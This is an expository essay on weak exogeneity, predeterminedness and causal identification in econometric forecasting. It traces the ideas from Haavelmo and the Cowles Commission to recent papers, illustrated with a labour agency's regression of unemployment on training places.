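# Weak exogeneity, conditional correlation and causal identification in short-run forecasting

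## Predicting an outcome and changing it are different questions

Economists use statistical methods both to forecast and to evaluate policy. A forecaster might predict next quarter's unemployment, sales or inflation from existing figures, while a policy analyst might estimate what unemployment would be if a government spent more on training. Both usually start from a regression, an equation that predicts one variable from others. A regression that forecasts well can still get the direction of a policy's effect wrong. Since the 1940s econometricians have tried to establish what each task requires, and much of their vocabulary came out of that effort, including the term weak exogeneity (roughly, the condition under which an analyst can take a variable as given without losing information).

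Suppose a labour agency records its region's unemployment rate, y, and the number of places on its training courses, x, each month. Every month an analyst regresses y, the outcome, on x, the regressor. In the simplest version, the analyst uses least squares, which fits the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the past pairs of figures. Suppose also that the line slopes upward, so that months with more training places tend to have higher unemployment.

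If the analyst knows that there are many places this month, but the unemployment figure is not out yet, they can reasonably guess from the line that unemployment is higher than usual. This guess is an estimate of the conditional expectation, E[y | x], which is the average outcome y among cases in which the regressor x takes a given value. Here it is the average unemployment rate among months in which the agency has x places.

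The agency's director, by contrast, wants to know what unemployment would be if the agency created more places. That quantity is E[y | do(x)], the average unemployment rate if someone set the number of places to x, whatever the number would otherwise have been. The "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. Statisticians often express the same idea through potential outcomes, the values y would take under each possible setting of x.

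The slope is probably upward because the ministry pays for more course places when the region is in a slump, and the slump also puts people out of work. The slump would then be a confounder, a common cause of the regressor and the outcome. The number of places is a useful signal of unemployment because a month with many places is probably a month in a slump. But the director wouldn't cause a slump by adding places in an ordinary month, so the upward slope is not a reason to close the courses.

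The analyst can add more regressors, such as the number of job vacancies or last month's unemployment. The coefficient on training places then measures a conditional correlation, which is the association between places and unemployment when the other regressors are held fixed, whatever the reason for that association. Adding regressors often improves the forecast and may remove some of the confounding, but only confounding that works through variables the analyst has measured. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, illustrates this with the demand for a good. The effect of price on the quantity demanded when every other cause is held constant differs from its effect when causes the economist cannot observe are allowed to vary with price. Only the effect with every other cause held constant is causal in the economist's usual sense of "other things equal".

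### Two kinds of error

Actual unemployment almost never falls exactly on the line. The prediction error is the gap between the outcome and its best prediction from the regressors. It is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction, because if any correlation remained, a different line could have predicted better.

In the causal equation y = c + βx + u, β is the change in unemployment that one more training place would cause. The structural error u contains every cause of unemployment that the equation leaves out, such as the slump, a factory closure or a bad harvest. Unlike a least-squares residual, u can be correlated with x. In the agency's case, the slump is part of u and also raises x, so u and x are correlated and the least-squares slope is not β.

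People who say that a regressor is "uncorrelated with the error" therefore have to say which coefficient they mean. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, gives an example from John Pratt and Robert Schlaifer. If y = bx + z, where z is unobserved, then it is also true that y = (b + 1)x + w, with w = z − x. If z averages zero at every value of x, then w averages −x. So whether x is unrelated to "the error" depends on whether the coefficient is b or b + 1, and we cannot tell from data on x and y which of them is causal. A forecaster can choose the coefficient that makes the error uncorrelated with x, but that coefficient may not be β, which is defined by a thought experiment in which somebody changes x.

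### What "short run" means here

The forecast horizon is the time between the last period with data and the period being forecast. An analyst who uses figures up to March to predict April has a horizon of one month. "Short run" here means a horizon of a few periods, over which the forecaster assumes that institutions and behaviour stay as they were when the data were collected. (In the theory of the firm, the same phrase means a period too brief for a firm to change its plant.) The agency therefore assumes that the ministry will keep funding places by the same rule and that jobseekers will keep enrolling for the same reasons.

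The short run is defined here more by the assumption of stability than by the length of the forecast, so if the ministry scraps its funding rule on 1 April, even the one-month forecast falls outside it. Stability justifies using an E[y | x] estimated from past months to predict the next month. It does not make E[y | x] equal to E[y | do(x)], because a confounded association can stay stable for years.

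### Haavelmo's two equations

The distinction got its first clear mathematical treatment from Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who spent the Second World War in the United States and won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1989. His 1943 article on systems of simultaneous equations, whose main formulas Bjerkholt (2010), in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, reproduces, opens with a system of two lines:

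y = ax + ε₁

x = by + ε₂

The errors ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other, average zero and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². Haavelmo's variables were abstract, but the agency fits them. Let a be the effect of training places on unemployment, which is negative if training works, and let b be the ministry's response to unemployment, which is positive if it funds more places in bad months. A reader might expect average unemployment, given x places, to equal ax. It does not. For normally distributed errors the answer is

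E[y | x] = x · (aσ₂² + bσ₁²) / (σ₂² + b²σ₁²).

The reason is that anything that pushes unemployment up, such as a large ε₁, also raises the number of training places through the second equation. Months with many places therefore tend to be months with a high ε₁, and the regression slope attributes part of the effect of ε₁ to the places. The slope equals a if the ministry does not respond to unemployment (b = 0) or if nothing but training moves unemployment (σ₁² = 0). With a negative and b positive, the slope always lies above a, so the regression makes training look less useful than it is. Once bσ₁² is larger than the absolute value of aσ₂², the slope turns positive and training looks harmful. Influence in both directions is enough to cause this bias, even without a confounder. Even when the slope is a biased estimate of a, it remains the right number for predicting y from x as long as a,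 b and the two variances do not change.

Haavelmo ended the article with a small model of a national economy. Consumption depends on income, investment depends on the change in consumption, and income is the sum of the two. An outside observer who predicts consumption from income should not use the coefficient α from the consumption equation, because income also responds to consumption. If the government varies its spending to hold income at a chosen level, income no longer responds to consumption, and the consumption equation without its error term gives expected consumption at that level of income. Haavelmo compared the observer to an astronomer, who cannot interfere with the course of events, and contrasted the astronomer with a planner, who can. As Bjerkholt recounts, the astronomer needs "equations of prediction" and the planner needs "equations of theory".

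In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces his do notation to this passage. Haavelmo simulated a policy by modifying only the equation that determines the controlled variable. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold deleted that equation instead, and Pearl's do(x) denotes this deletion. Deleting the second of Haavelmo's two equations and holding x at a chosen value gives E[y | do(x)] = ax.

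Researchers were slow to grasp this distinction. Pearl describes a dispute in 1992 between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth over the meaning of the coefficient a. Goldberger took ax to be the expected value of y if x were fixed. Wermuth objected that a could not have that meaning because ax is not E[y | x]. Each quoted Haavelmo against the other. Pearl concludes that both were right, because a has a causal meaning but, taken alone, does not describe a feature of the joint distribution of x and y. Some economists have reservations about the do-calculus, Pearl's wider system of rules, and *Causality and Econometrics* warns economists against adopting it uncritically. The distinction does not depend on Pearl's notation, since Haavelmo drew it without that notation.

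*The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) connects this distinction to the kind of data economists have. Haavelmo distinguished the experiments economists would like to run, which isolate one influence from the rest, from "the stream of experiments that Nature is steadily turning out", which economists can only watch. He thought that many economic theories, especially the more profound ones, describe experiments of the first kind, while most economic data come from the second. He also noted that economists often find very close relationships in one period that break down in the next. These breakdowns did not persuade him that economic life has no constant laws, a claim he considered untestable, but they do show that a good fit in one period does not guarantee a good forecast for the next.

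### Marschak and Koopmans

In a 1941 note asking the Rockefeller Foundation for money to employ Haavelmo, which Bjerkholt quotes, Jakob Marschak separated "meteorological" inference, the prediction of events nobody controls, from "engineering" inference, the estimation of what a policy would do. He added that the regression coefficients suited to one purpose are "often numerically quite different" from those suited to the other. Marschak became research director of the Cowles Commission in Chicago in 1943 and made Haavelmo's ideas central to the work of the group, which later shaped much of modern econometrics.

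Marschak wrote to Haavelmo in May 1943 to ask, among other things, whether a forecaster could fit the prediction equations by least squares. Haavelmo said yes, with a reservation about efficiency. Least squares works, at least in large samples, for any equation whose error is uncorrelated with the variables on its right-hand side. Prediction equations have this property, unlike the theoretical equations in the 1943 article. However, two of the article's prediction equations contained four coefficients that depended on only three underlying parameters, and a forecaster who fitted the equations separately would ignore that link. Haavelmo was not sure whether using the link would give better estimates. A pure forecaster can therefore do without theory, though it can be of some use by reducing the number of parameters to estimate from the same data.

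Economists call a variable endogenous if their model is meant to explain it and exogenous if they take it as given. In *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?* (1950, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan 1995), Tjalling Koopmans asked when an economist may leave part of the system unmodelled, and he identified two principles that economists used to decide which variables were exogenous. The departmental principle treats variables as exogenous if they lie wholly or partly outside economics, such as weather, population or political events. The causal principle treats variables as exogenous if they influence the others without being influenced by them. Economists often apply the causal principle loosely, to variables that they presume the others influence only slightly.

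The two principles can disagree about the labour agency. If parliament funds the training, the departmental principle treats the number of places as exogenous because it is a political matter. But if parliament votes more money when unemployment is high, the number is not exogenous on the causal principle. Neither principle settles the statistical question in Koopmans's title, which is whether an analyst can estimate the equations of interest while ignoring how the remaining variables are determined. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) took up that question in *Exogeneity*. The idea behind weak exogeneity is their definition of a variable as exogenous for a given purpose if the analyst can condition on it without losing relevant information in the sample.

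In a 1953 essay on economic measurement for policy and prediction, Marschak argued that a forecaster needs to know the structure only when it is going to change. The Cowles economists used "structure" to mean the underlying behavioural equations, such as Haavelmo's two lines with their separate coefficients a and b. While the ministry keeps its funding rule, the agency's analyst can predict unemployment from training places without knowing a or b. If the ministry plans to replace the rule with funding for a fixed number of places, the old slope will no longer apply, and the analyst needs to know a.

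Leamer, writing some thirty years later about vector autoregressions (systems in which each variable is regressed on past values of itself and of the others), came to a similar view. Leamer took for granted that they were useful for forecasting, but denied that they could support causal conclusions without economic theory unless someone had already tried the change in question. In that case, the correlations observed during the trial can be used to plan the next attempt without any theory. If an agency had once opened extra courses in months picked by lottery, it could compare unemployment in those months with unemployment in the rest, and the difference would estimate the effect the director wants to know.

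## What it means to take a regressor as given

The labour agency's analyst takes the number of training places as given, in the sense that the analyst predicts unemployment from it without modelling how the ministry decides that number. Economists often call such a regressor "predetermined", but they use the word to mean three different things: that the forecaster already knows the regressor's value, that the regressor is unrelated to the equation's errors, or that the forecaster does not need to model the regressor. A regressor can have one of these properties and lack another.

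Suppose the ministry announces June's training places in April. An analyst who forecasts June unemployment in May then knows the number of places. But the ministry may have chosen a high number because its economists expected a slump. The slump is part of the structural error for June, so the number is correlated with that error even though the ministry announced it two months early. If the ministry instead drew the number by lottery on 1 June, the analyst would not know it in May, but it would be unrelated to everything else that affects June unemployment.

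From here on, "predetermined" refers only to the relation between a regressor and the errors of an equation. Weak exogeneity is the condition under which the analyst does not need to model the regressor.

### Predetermined and strictly exogenous regressors

Take the equation y_t = c + βx_t + u_t, where t is the month. Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, gives the conventional definitions in terms of covariances:

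x_t is predetermined if Cov(x_t, u_{t+i}) = 0 for i = 0, 1, 2, …

x_t is strictly exogenous if Cov(x_t, u_{t+i}) = 0 for every i, including negative values.

A predetermined regressor may depend on past errors, which strict exogeneity rules out. If a factory closure raises unemployment in March and the ministry responds with more places in April, April's places are correlated with March's error and so are not strictly exogenous. They can still be predetermined, provided they are unrelated to the errors of April and later months.

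This feedback is common because people choose many regressors in light of past outcomes. In *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate*, Bonhomme, Dano and Graham (2023) give the example of a firm that adjusts its capital spending after a shock to its productivity. Strict exogeneity is impossible when last month's outcome is a regressor, because y_{t−1} contains u_{t−1}.

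Whether a regressor satisfies either definition depends on which error is meant. Cov(x_t, u_t) = 0 always holds when u_t is the prediction error, but when u_t is the structural error it is a claim about how the ministry sets the number of places. Engle and colleagues complained in 1979 that earlier definitions of exogeneity did not clearly distinguish a property that the analyst builds in from a hypothesis that might fail.

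Even for the prediction error, construction guarantees only the condition for the current month. Slumps last, so a forecaster who regresses unemployment on the current month's places alone may find that March's places help to predict April's error. The usual remedy is to add past values as regressors. Ragnar Nymoen (2014), in a lecture at the University of Oslo, shows how this works in a vector autoregression of unemployment and places with one lag. Call the two prediction errors ε_yt and ε_xt, with covariance σ_xy, and let σ_x² be the variance of ε_xt. The forecaster can rearrange the system into an equation for unemployment that includes the current number of places:

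y_t = φy_{t−1} + β₀x_t + β₁x_{t−1} + ε_t, with ε_t = ε_yt − (σ_xy/σ_x²)ε_xt.

The new error ε_t is the part of the surprise in unemployment that the surprise in places does not predict. Its covariance with ε_xt is σ_xy − (σ_xy/σ_x²)σ_x² = 0. If the errors are normally distributed and the system has enough lags, all the regressors in this equation, including x_t, are predetermined. This requires no assumption about the ministry. In Haavelmo's system of mutual influence, by contrast, x_t is correlated with the structural error of the unemployment equation. The same variable can be exogenous in one model of the data and not in another, which Nymoen calls a paradox, because the two models define different errors and coefficients.

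### The definition of weak exogeneity

Engle and colleagues avoided errors altogether and defined weak exogeneity by the distribution of the observed variables. The published version of their article appeared in *Econometrica* in 1983. Their definition starts from the fact that any joint distribution of y and x factors into two parts:

f(y, x; θ) = f(y | x; λ₁) · f(x; λ₂).

The first part on the right is the conditional model, which describes the outcome given the regressor. The second is the marginal model, which describes the regressor. The vector θ contains the parameters of the joint distribution, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the parameters of the conditional and marginal models. With time-series data, every density is also conditional on the past.

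The analyst rarely wants to know everything in θ. Let ψ be the parameters of interest, such as the slope of a forecasting equation or the effect of a policy. Then x is weakly exogenous for ψ if the analyst can choose λ₁ and λ₂ so that two conditions hold:

1. ψ is a function of λ₁ alone.
2. λ₁ and λ₂ are variation free, which means that the value of one places no limits on the value of the other.

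Maximum likelihood estimation shows why these conditions are enough. The likelihood is the probability (or density) of the observed data, viewed as a function of the parameters, and the method picks the parameters that make it largest. After taking logarithms, the factorisation becomes a sum:

log L(θ) = Σ log f(y_t | x_t; λ₁) + Σ log f(x_t; λ₂).

If λ₁ and λ₂ are variation free, the analyst can maximise the first sum without looking at the second, because no choice of λ₁ restricts the values λ₂ can take. If ψ also depends only on λ₁, the first sum contains all the sample information about ψ. The analyst can then ignore the ministry's funding rule and estimate ψ from the conditional model without loss. Statisticians call a factorisation with variation-free parameters a cut. In Bayesian terms, if λ₁ and λ₂ are independent in the prior, they are also independent in the posterior.

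The definition requires only that some suitable choice of λ₁ and λ₂ exists, but textbooks sometimes describe weak exogeneity as if it depended on which symbols appear in which formula. *Exogeneity Revisited* (Pearl, 2010) criticises William Greene's econometrics textbook on this point, using two variables that each take the values 0 and 1. Suppose x = 1 in months with many training places and y = 1 in months with high unemployment. If we describe the joint distribution by the probabilities of the four combinations, all four appear in both the conditional and the marginal model, so on a literal reading of the textbook no variable could ever be exogenous. But we can also describe it by the probability of many places and the probability of high unemployment in each kind of month. These three numbers can vary freely, and only the last two belong to the conditional model.

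Weak exogeneity depends on whether the conditional model determines the quantity of interest. Suppose unemployment is high in 30% of the months with few places and in 60% of the months with many. The odds of high unemployment are then (0.6/0.4)/(0.3/0.7) = 3.5 times as high in months with many places, however often the ministry funds many places. The share of all months that have both many places and high unemployment does depend on how often the ministry funds many places. It is 30% if half of all months have many places, but 12% if a fifth do. So x is weakly exogenous for the odds ratio but not for the overall share.

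Pearl raises a more serious objection, that the 1983 definition does not distinguish structural parameters from statistical ones. Pollock similarly observes that Engle and colleagues changed the meaning of "exogeneity" so much that they could find it in equations with no behavioural interpretation. The objection is a fair warning about the word, but it is less damaging to the definition, which lets the analyst choose ψ and whose answer depends on that choice. The definition also does not require λ₁ to stay the same if somebody changes λ₂, a stronger property that Engle and colleagues called super exogeneity.

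### Two normal variables

The standard illustration uses two variables with a joint normal distribution. Let their means be μ_y and μ_x, their variances σ_yy and σ_xx, and their covariance σ_xy. The conditional expectation of y is then a straight line, E[y | x] = α + βx, with

β = σ_xy/σ_xx, α = μ_y − βμ_x, and residual variance σ² = σ_yy − σ_xy²/σ_xx.

The joint distribution has five parameters. The conditional model has three (α, β and σ²) and the marginal model has two (μ_x and σ_xx). As long as the variances are positive, any values of the three can be combined with any values of the two to give a valid joint distribution, with μ_y = α + βμ_x, σ_xy = βσ_xx and σ_yy = σ² + β²σ_xx. So the two sets of parameters are variation free, and x is weakly exogenous for the regression of y on x.

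The same argument works with x as the outcome and y as the regressor. It gives E[x | y] = γ + δy, with δ = σ_xy/σ_yy, and y is weakly exogenous for this reverse regression.

Suppose unemployment averages 6% with a variance of 1, the number of training places (in hundreds) averages 10 with a variance of 4, and the covariance is 1. The regression of unemployment on places has a slope of 0.25, so a month with 100 more places than average tends to have unemployment a quarter of a point above average. The reverse regression has a slope of 1, so a month with unemployment one point above average tends to have 100 more places than average. Both regressions are good for prediction, and in each the regressor is weakly exogenous for the slope.

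The causal effect could still be different. In one world, 100 places lower unemployment by 0.2 points, the ministry funds 150 places for every point of unemployment, and the independent errors in Haavelmo's two equations have variances of 1.56 and 3.25. In another, the ministry ignores unemployment and 100 places raise it by 0.25 points. Both worlds produce exactly the variances and covariance above, and in both the number of places is weakly exogenous for the slope of 0.25. In the first world it is not weakly exogenous for the causal effect of −0.2, because α, β and σ² alone do not determine that effect. An analyst who says only that "places are weakly exogenous" has therefore not said whether the regression shows the effect of training.

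For normal variables, weak exogeneity holds in both directions, so it cannot show which variable causes which. It can fail in one direction for other distributions. In *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity*, Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf (2015) consider an x drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions, as it might be if the ministry alternated between a generous and a tight budget, and a y equal to c + βx plus a normal error. The parameters of the mixture and those of the line can vary independently of each other, so x is weakly exogenous for the regression of y on x. In the reverse direction, the best prediction of x depends on which budget probably produced the observed y. That probability involves the same parameters as the marginal distribution of y. The parameters of the marginal distribution and those of the distribution of x given y therefore cannot vary independently,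 so y is not weakly exogenous for the distribution of x given y.

Zhang and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a test of causal direction. They resample the data many times, estimate the marginal and conditional distributions on each resample, and check whether the two sets of estimates vary together. If the estimates vary independently in only one direction, they take that to be the causal direction. But the inference assumes that one variable causes the other and that the two have no common cause. The agency's analyst could not assume this, because the slump is a common cause. If the estimates varied together in both directions, that would at least hint at a confounder. In the mixture example, the asymmetry also depends on assuming a straight line with normal errors, since with no restriction on the joint distribution the parameters would be free to vary independently in either factorisation.

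### When the conditions come apart

Engle and colleagues separated weak exogeneity from predeterminedness because neither guarantees the other. Pollock illustrates one half of this with the cobweb model, an old model of farm prices. In logarithms, measured from their averages, the price p_t depends on the current harvest q_t, and the harvest depends on last year's price:

p_t = βq_t + ε_t

q_t = πp_{t−1} + ν_t

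Farmers plant before they know the price, and Pollock assumes that shocks to the harvest are unrelated to shocks to the market, so the harvest q_t is predetermined in the price equation. It is not strictly exogenous, because a shock to this year's price changes next year's harvest. If β and π can take any values, q_t is also weakly exogenous for β.

Suppose the economist believes that the market is stable, so that prices return to normal in ever smaller swings after a shock. Substituting the second equation into the first gives p_t = βπp_{t−1} plus an error, and stability requires |βπ| < 1. If π is 0.8, β must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, and if π is 2, β must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Data on how farmers respond to prices therefore carry information about β. The parameters are no longer variation free, so q_t is no longer weakly exogenous, although it is still predetermined.

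In practice this failure does little harm. The least-squares estimate of β still approaches the true value as the sample grows, and the economist who ignores the farmers' equation loses only the information in the bound. That information adds very little when the estimate is well inside the bound.

A failure of the other condition, that ψ depend on λ₁ alone, is more serious. Nymoen gives an example from the vector autoregression. The current value x_t is predetermined in the equation for y_t, and weakly exogenous for the coefficients in that equation. But how quickly the whole system settles down after a shock depends on how x responds to past values of y and x. That response is in the marginal model, so the analyst cannot work out the speed from the conditional model alone, however much data is available.

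Records on individuals can produce the same problem in a less obvious way. Bonhomme and colleagues study a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a job, and a yes-or-no regressor, such as being on a course, over several periods for each person. People differ in some lasting, unobserved trait α, perhaps motivation. The regressor is predetermined given α, but may respond to past outcomes in any way. The likelihood for one person is then the probability of the outcomes times the probability of the person's choices given past outcomes, averaged over the possible values of α and weighted by the probability of each value.

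Because α appears in all three, the average does not split into one factor for the outcomes and another for the choices. The researcher therefore cannot drop the model of how people come to be on courses, even though the regressor is predetermined. If the regressor were strictly exogenous, the likelihood would split and that model could be dropped. Bonhomme and colleagues prove that without restrictions on how people choose, the data do not determine a single value for the regressor's coefficient in most familiar models of this kind, including the widely used logit model. This is true however many periods the data cover, though in their numerical examples the range of possible values was often narrow enough to be informative.

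A variable can also be weakly exogenous without being predetermined. Suppose unemployment follows y_t = βx_t + u_t, leaving out the constant, and slumps persist, so that u_t = ρu_{t−1} + e_t. The ministry responds to last month's unemployment according to x_t = γy_{t−1} + v_t. The new shocks e_t and v_t are unrelated to each other and to the past.

In the first equation, x_t is not predetermined. A slump that began last month raised unemployment then, which raises the number of training places now, and the slump is still part of u_t. If β is −0.2, γ is 1.5, ρ is 0.8, and u_t and v_t each have a variance of 1, a regression of unemployment on places has a slope of about +0.17 in a large sample. Training then appears to raise unemployment when it actually lowers it.

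But the analyst can subtract ρ times last month's equation from this month's, which gives

y_t = βx_t + ρy_{t−1} − βρx_{t−1} + e_t.

This is the conditional model, and β is one of its parameters. The marginal model contains only γ and the variance of v_t. If the analyst does not also impose stability, the parameters of the two models can vary freely, and x_t is weakly exogenous for β. Here, adding last month's unemployment and places to the regression corrects the misleading slope without modelling the ministry. This works because x_t is related to u_t only through persistence. If the ministry could also anticipate this month's shock, e_t would be correlated with x_t and the added lags would not remove the bias.

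### A second meaning of the term

Many economists now use "weak exogeneity" to mean something close to predeterminedness. *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* (Mikusheva and Sølvsten, 2024) defines it as E[u_t | x_t, x_{t−1}, …] = 0, so the structural error averages zero whatever the current and past values of the regressors. The paper describes this as the most used identifying assumption in time series. Other writers call the same condition present-and-past exogeneity or sequential exogeneity. This condition concerns the error, whereas the 1983 condition concerns where the information on a parameter lies, and the two examples above show that the difference is substantive. A reader who meets the term in a recent article should check which definition it uses.

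The condition in this newer sense is the usual justification for least squares with data over time. It is a textbook result that feedback from outcomes to later regressors biases the estimates. Mikusheva and Sølvsten prove that this bias, which economists have generally thought small, can be large when there are many regressors. They also prove that it need not disappear as the sample grows if the number of regressors grows in proportion.

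They explain this by how least squares handles control variables. To estimate the coefficient on training places, least squares first removes the part of places that the other regressors predict, then relates the remainder to unemployment. The first step uses the whole sample, so the remainder for March depends partly on April's figures. If April's places responded to March's error, the remainder for March is correlated with that error, even though March's places were not.

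Mikusheva and Sølvsten work through a case in which only one regressor responds to past errors, with x_t = x̃_t + au_{t−1}, where x̃_t is strictly exogenous. Let σ² be the variance of u_t, and let M be the matrix that removes the influence of the other regressors. The correlation created by the first step then adds, on average,

aσ² Σ M_{t,t−1}

to the numerator of the least-squares estimate, and so biases it. Each M_{t,t−1} measures how much last month's value enters this month's adjusted value. If the controls are uncorrelated with one another, the sum equals minus the total of their correlations with their own previous values. A control that changes slowly therefore adds almost −1 to the sum, and one that jumps about at random adds nearly nothing.

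With 200 months of data, σ² = 1, x̃_t of variance 1 and a = 0.5, the bias in the coefficient is a negligible −0.002 or so when the constant is the only control. With 50 controls whose correlations with their previous values average 0.8, the bias is about −0.08, which is larger than the coefficient's standard error. The bias is negative because the ministry adds places after bad months, which makes a positive. It makes training look more useful than it is, the opposite of the bias in Haavelmo's system.

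To see how much this matters in practice, Mikusheva and Sølvsten drew regressions at random from a large collection of US macroeconomic series, observed for 200 quarters. The bias in the direction of the feedback was about half a standard deviation with 25 regressors and about one with 50. Depending on the number of regressors, between 6% and 21% of the coefficients differed significantly from those of a corrected estimator they propose. The correction uses future values of the regressors to create a bias that cancels the original one. The feedback must last for a known, finite number of periods, but the analyst doesn't need to know which regressors respond to the outcome.

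### How the conditions rank

Even with few regressors, the consistency of least squares depends on which exogeneity condition holds. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Moriya and Noda (2026), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models*, organize the competing definitions of exogeneity by modelling the regressors and the structural errors together as a vector autoregression. They assume throughout that the new shocks to the regressors in any period are independent of the new shocks to the errors. The regressors and errors can then be related only through the past, with past values of either one influencing current values of the other.

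| Condition | Past errors may affect the regressor | Past regressors may affect the error | Does it guarantee that least squares is consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict exogeneity | No | No | Yes |
| "GLS-exogeneity" | Yes | No | No |
| Predetermined with respect to new shocks | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition in the table is weaker than the one above it. The last row uses "predetermined" in a looser sense than Pollock does. Here the regressor must be unrelated to future new shocks to the error, but it may be correlated with the current error as a whole. The earlier example with persistent slumps belongs in the middle row. The ministry responded to a past error, and because part of that error was still present a month later, the regression of unemployment on places gave a wrong estimate.

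Moriya and Noda prove that, for a fixed set of regressors, consistent least squares estimation requires only that the current regressors be uncorrelated with the current error. Strict exogeneity is sufficient for this but not necessary. For instance, if the structural errors do not persist, the ministry can respond to past unemployment without making the estimates inconsistent. Present-and-past exogeneity is also sufficient, but some systems that satisfy it belong in the middle row of the table and others only in the last.

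This difference affects which method to use. When errors persist, economists often use generalised least squares (GLS), which in simple cases subtracts ρ times last month's values from this month's before running the regression. The error in the transformed equation is e_t = u_t − ρu_{t−1}. If the regressor is unrelated to u_t but responds to u_{t−1}, it is correlated with e_t, so GLS is inconsistent while ordinary least squares is consistent. Mikusheva and Sølvsten cite a warning by Bruce Hansen and Kenneth West against using GLS on macroeconomic data for this reason. In the persistent-slump example, GLS is consistent and ordinary least squares is not, because the number of places is correlated with u_t but not with e_t. An analyst therefore cannot choose between the methods just by checking whether errors persist.

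### Testing for weak exogeneity

Whether weak exogeneity needs testing depends on the parameters of interest. Nymoen points out that it follows from the way the model is set up if the analyst wants only the coefficients of the conditional model and the series are stationary (their averages and variances do not drift over time). A forecaster who wants the best prediction of unemployment given the number of places is in this position.

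When the parameter of interest is a causal effect, the usual test is the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test. It requires an instrument, a variable that shifts x but affects y only through x. For the agency, this might be a cut in the national training budget that had nothing to do with unemployment. The analyst regresses places on the instrument and adds the residuals as an extra regressor in the equation for unemployment. If their coefficient is clearly different from zero, the part of places that the instrument does not explain is related to the structural error. In Nymoen's interpretation, the marginal model then contains information about β, and the test rejects weak exogeneity.

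The test's reliability depends on the instrument. If the budget cut also reduced unemployment benefits, and so changed unemployment directly, the test could reject exogeneity even if the number of places was exogenous. If the cut barely changed the number of places, the test would probably fail to detect endogeneity. Without any instrument, the residuals would be the number of places minus its average, so the regression could not separate their coefficient from β. Testing whether places are exogenous for the causal effect therefore requires more than figures for places and unemployment.

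Analysts have more to test when the series trend together. Household consumption and income both grow over time, but the gap between them tends to return to a normal level. Economists call such series cointegrated, and describe them with an error-correction model, in which each variable's change depends on last period's gap. Leaving out constants and further lags, and with all variables in logarithms:

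Δy_t = r(y_{t−1} − κx_{t−1}) + ε_yt

Δx_t = s(y_{t−1} − κx_{t−1}) + ε_xt

Here Δ means the change since the last period, κ describes the long-run relation, and r and s measure how strongly consumption and income respond to the gap. If s is zero, κ appears only in the conditional model, and income is weakly exogenous for κ. Otherwise κ appears in both equations, and an analyst who models only consumption loses information about κ. The analyst can test whether s is zero by estimating the equation for Δx_t.

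Jacobs and Wallis (2007) note that treating some variables in these models as weakly exogenous has become common practice. This is partly for convenience, because a full system soon has too many parameters. Moral-Benito and Serven (2015) state in *Testing Weak Exogeneity in Cointegrated Panels* that inference from such a partial model is valid only if the variables it takes as given are weakly exogenous. Urbain shows in *On Weak Exogeneity in Error Correction Models* that the condition behind the usual orthogonality tests, that those variables are uncorrelated with the equation's error, is generally not sufficient for weak exogeneity. For example, income could pass such a test and still respond to the gap.

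Economists use this test routinely in global vector autoregressions, which M. Hashem Pesaran and co-authors developed to link the economies of many countries. A single system with several variables for each of thirty countries would have far too many coefficients to estimate from the available data. The modeller therefore builds a separate model for each country and takes as given a few averages of foreign variables, such as output and interest rates, usually weighted by trade. The approach relies on these averages being weakly exogenous for the long-run relations in the country's model.

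To check this, the modeller regresses the change in each foreign variable on last period's gaps from the home country's long-run relations and on past changes in the home and foreign variables. An F-test then tests whether the coefficients on the gaps are jointly different from zero. For a small economy they should be zero, since a gap between Norwegian consumption and income should hardly affect average output abroad. The assumption is less plausible for the United States, and Pesaran and co-authors leave foreign financial variables such as share prices out of the US model because American markets influence foreign markets so strongly.

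A few rejections are not alarming. Testing four foreign variables in each of twenty-five countries takes a hundred tests, and at the 5% level about five would reject by chance even if every foreign variable were weakly exogenous. Passing the test also establishes less than the word "exogenous" suggests, because the test doesn't restrict the coefficients on past changes in the home variables. A country may therefore still influence foreign output for a few quarters. And because the test concerns the long-run relations, a foreign variable can pass it even if a common shock, such as a rise in the price of oil, moves it and the home economy in the same quarter.

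## Why a regression that is not causal can forecast well

A regression of unemployment on training places can get the sign of training's effect wrong and still be the best way to predict unemployment from the number of places. The argument for this has three premises:

1. If a forecaster wants the smallest average squared error, the best prediction of y from x is the conditional expectation, E[y | x].
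2. With enough data, a regression comes close to E[y | x], or to the straight line that best approximates it.
3. The relation between x and y in the forecast period will be the same as in the data.

If all three hold, the fitted line will keep predicting about as well as any straight line could. None of them is about causes, so the argument holds whether training lowers unemployment, raises it or does nothing.

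### The conditional expectation as the best predictor

Under squared error, the best single guess of an uncertain quantity is its mean. Pollock, in *Econometrics*, derives this with calculus and extends it to the case in which the forecaster has already observed x, where the best guess is the mean of y given x. To see why no other rule can do better, write m(x) for E[y | x] and g(x) for any rival forecasting rule. Then

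E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − g(x))²].

The cross-product term is zero because y − m(x) averages zero at every value of x. The forecaster's rule, g(x), affects only the last term, which is zero when g(x) equals m(x) and positive otherwise.

The first term on the right is the error that remains even with the best rule. Dufour (2008) correspondingly splits the variance of y into the variance of m(x) and the average variance of y at given values of x. A forecaster can reduce the second part only by finding regressors that carry more information about y. Regressors can carry this information without affecting y, just as a thermometer carries information about the weather without affecting it.

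Least squares estimates the line a + bx that is closest to m(x) on average, with slope b = Cov(x, y)/Var(x). If m(x) is a straight line, the two are the same.

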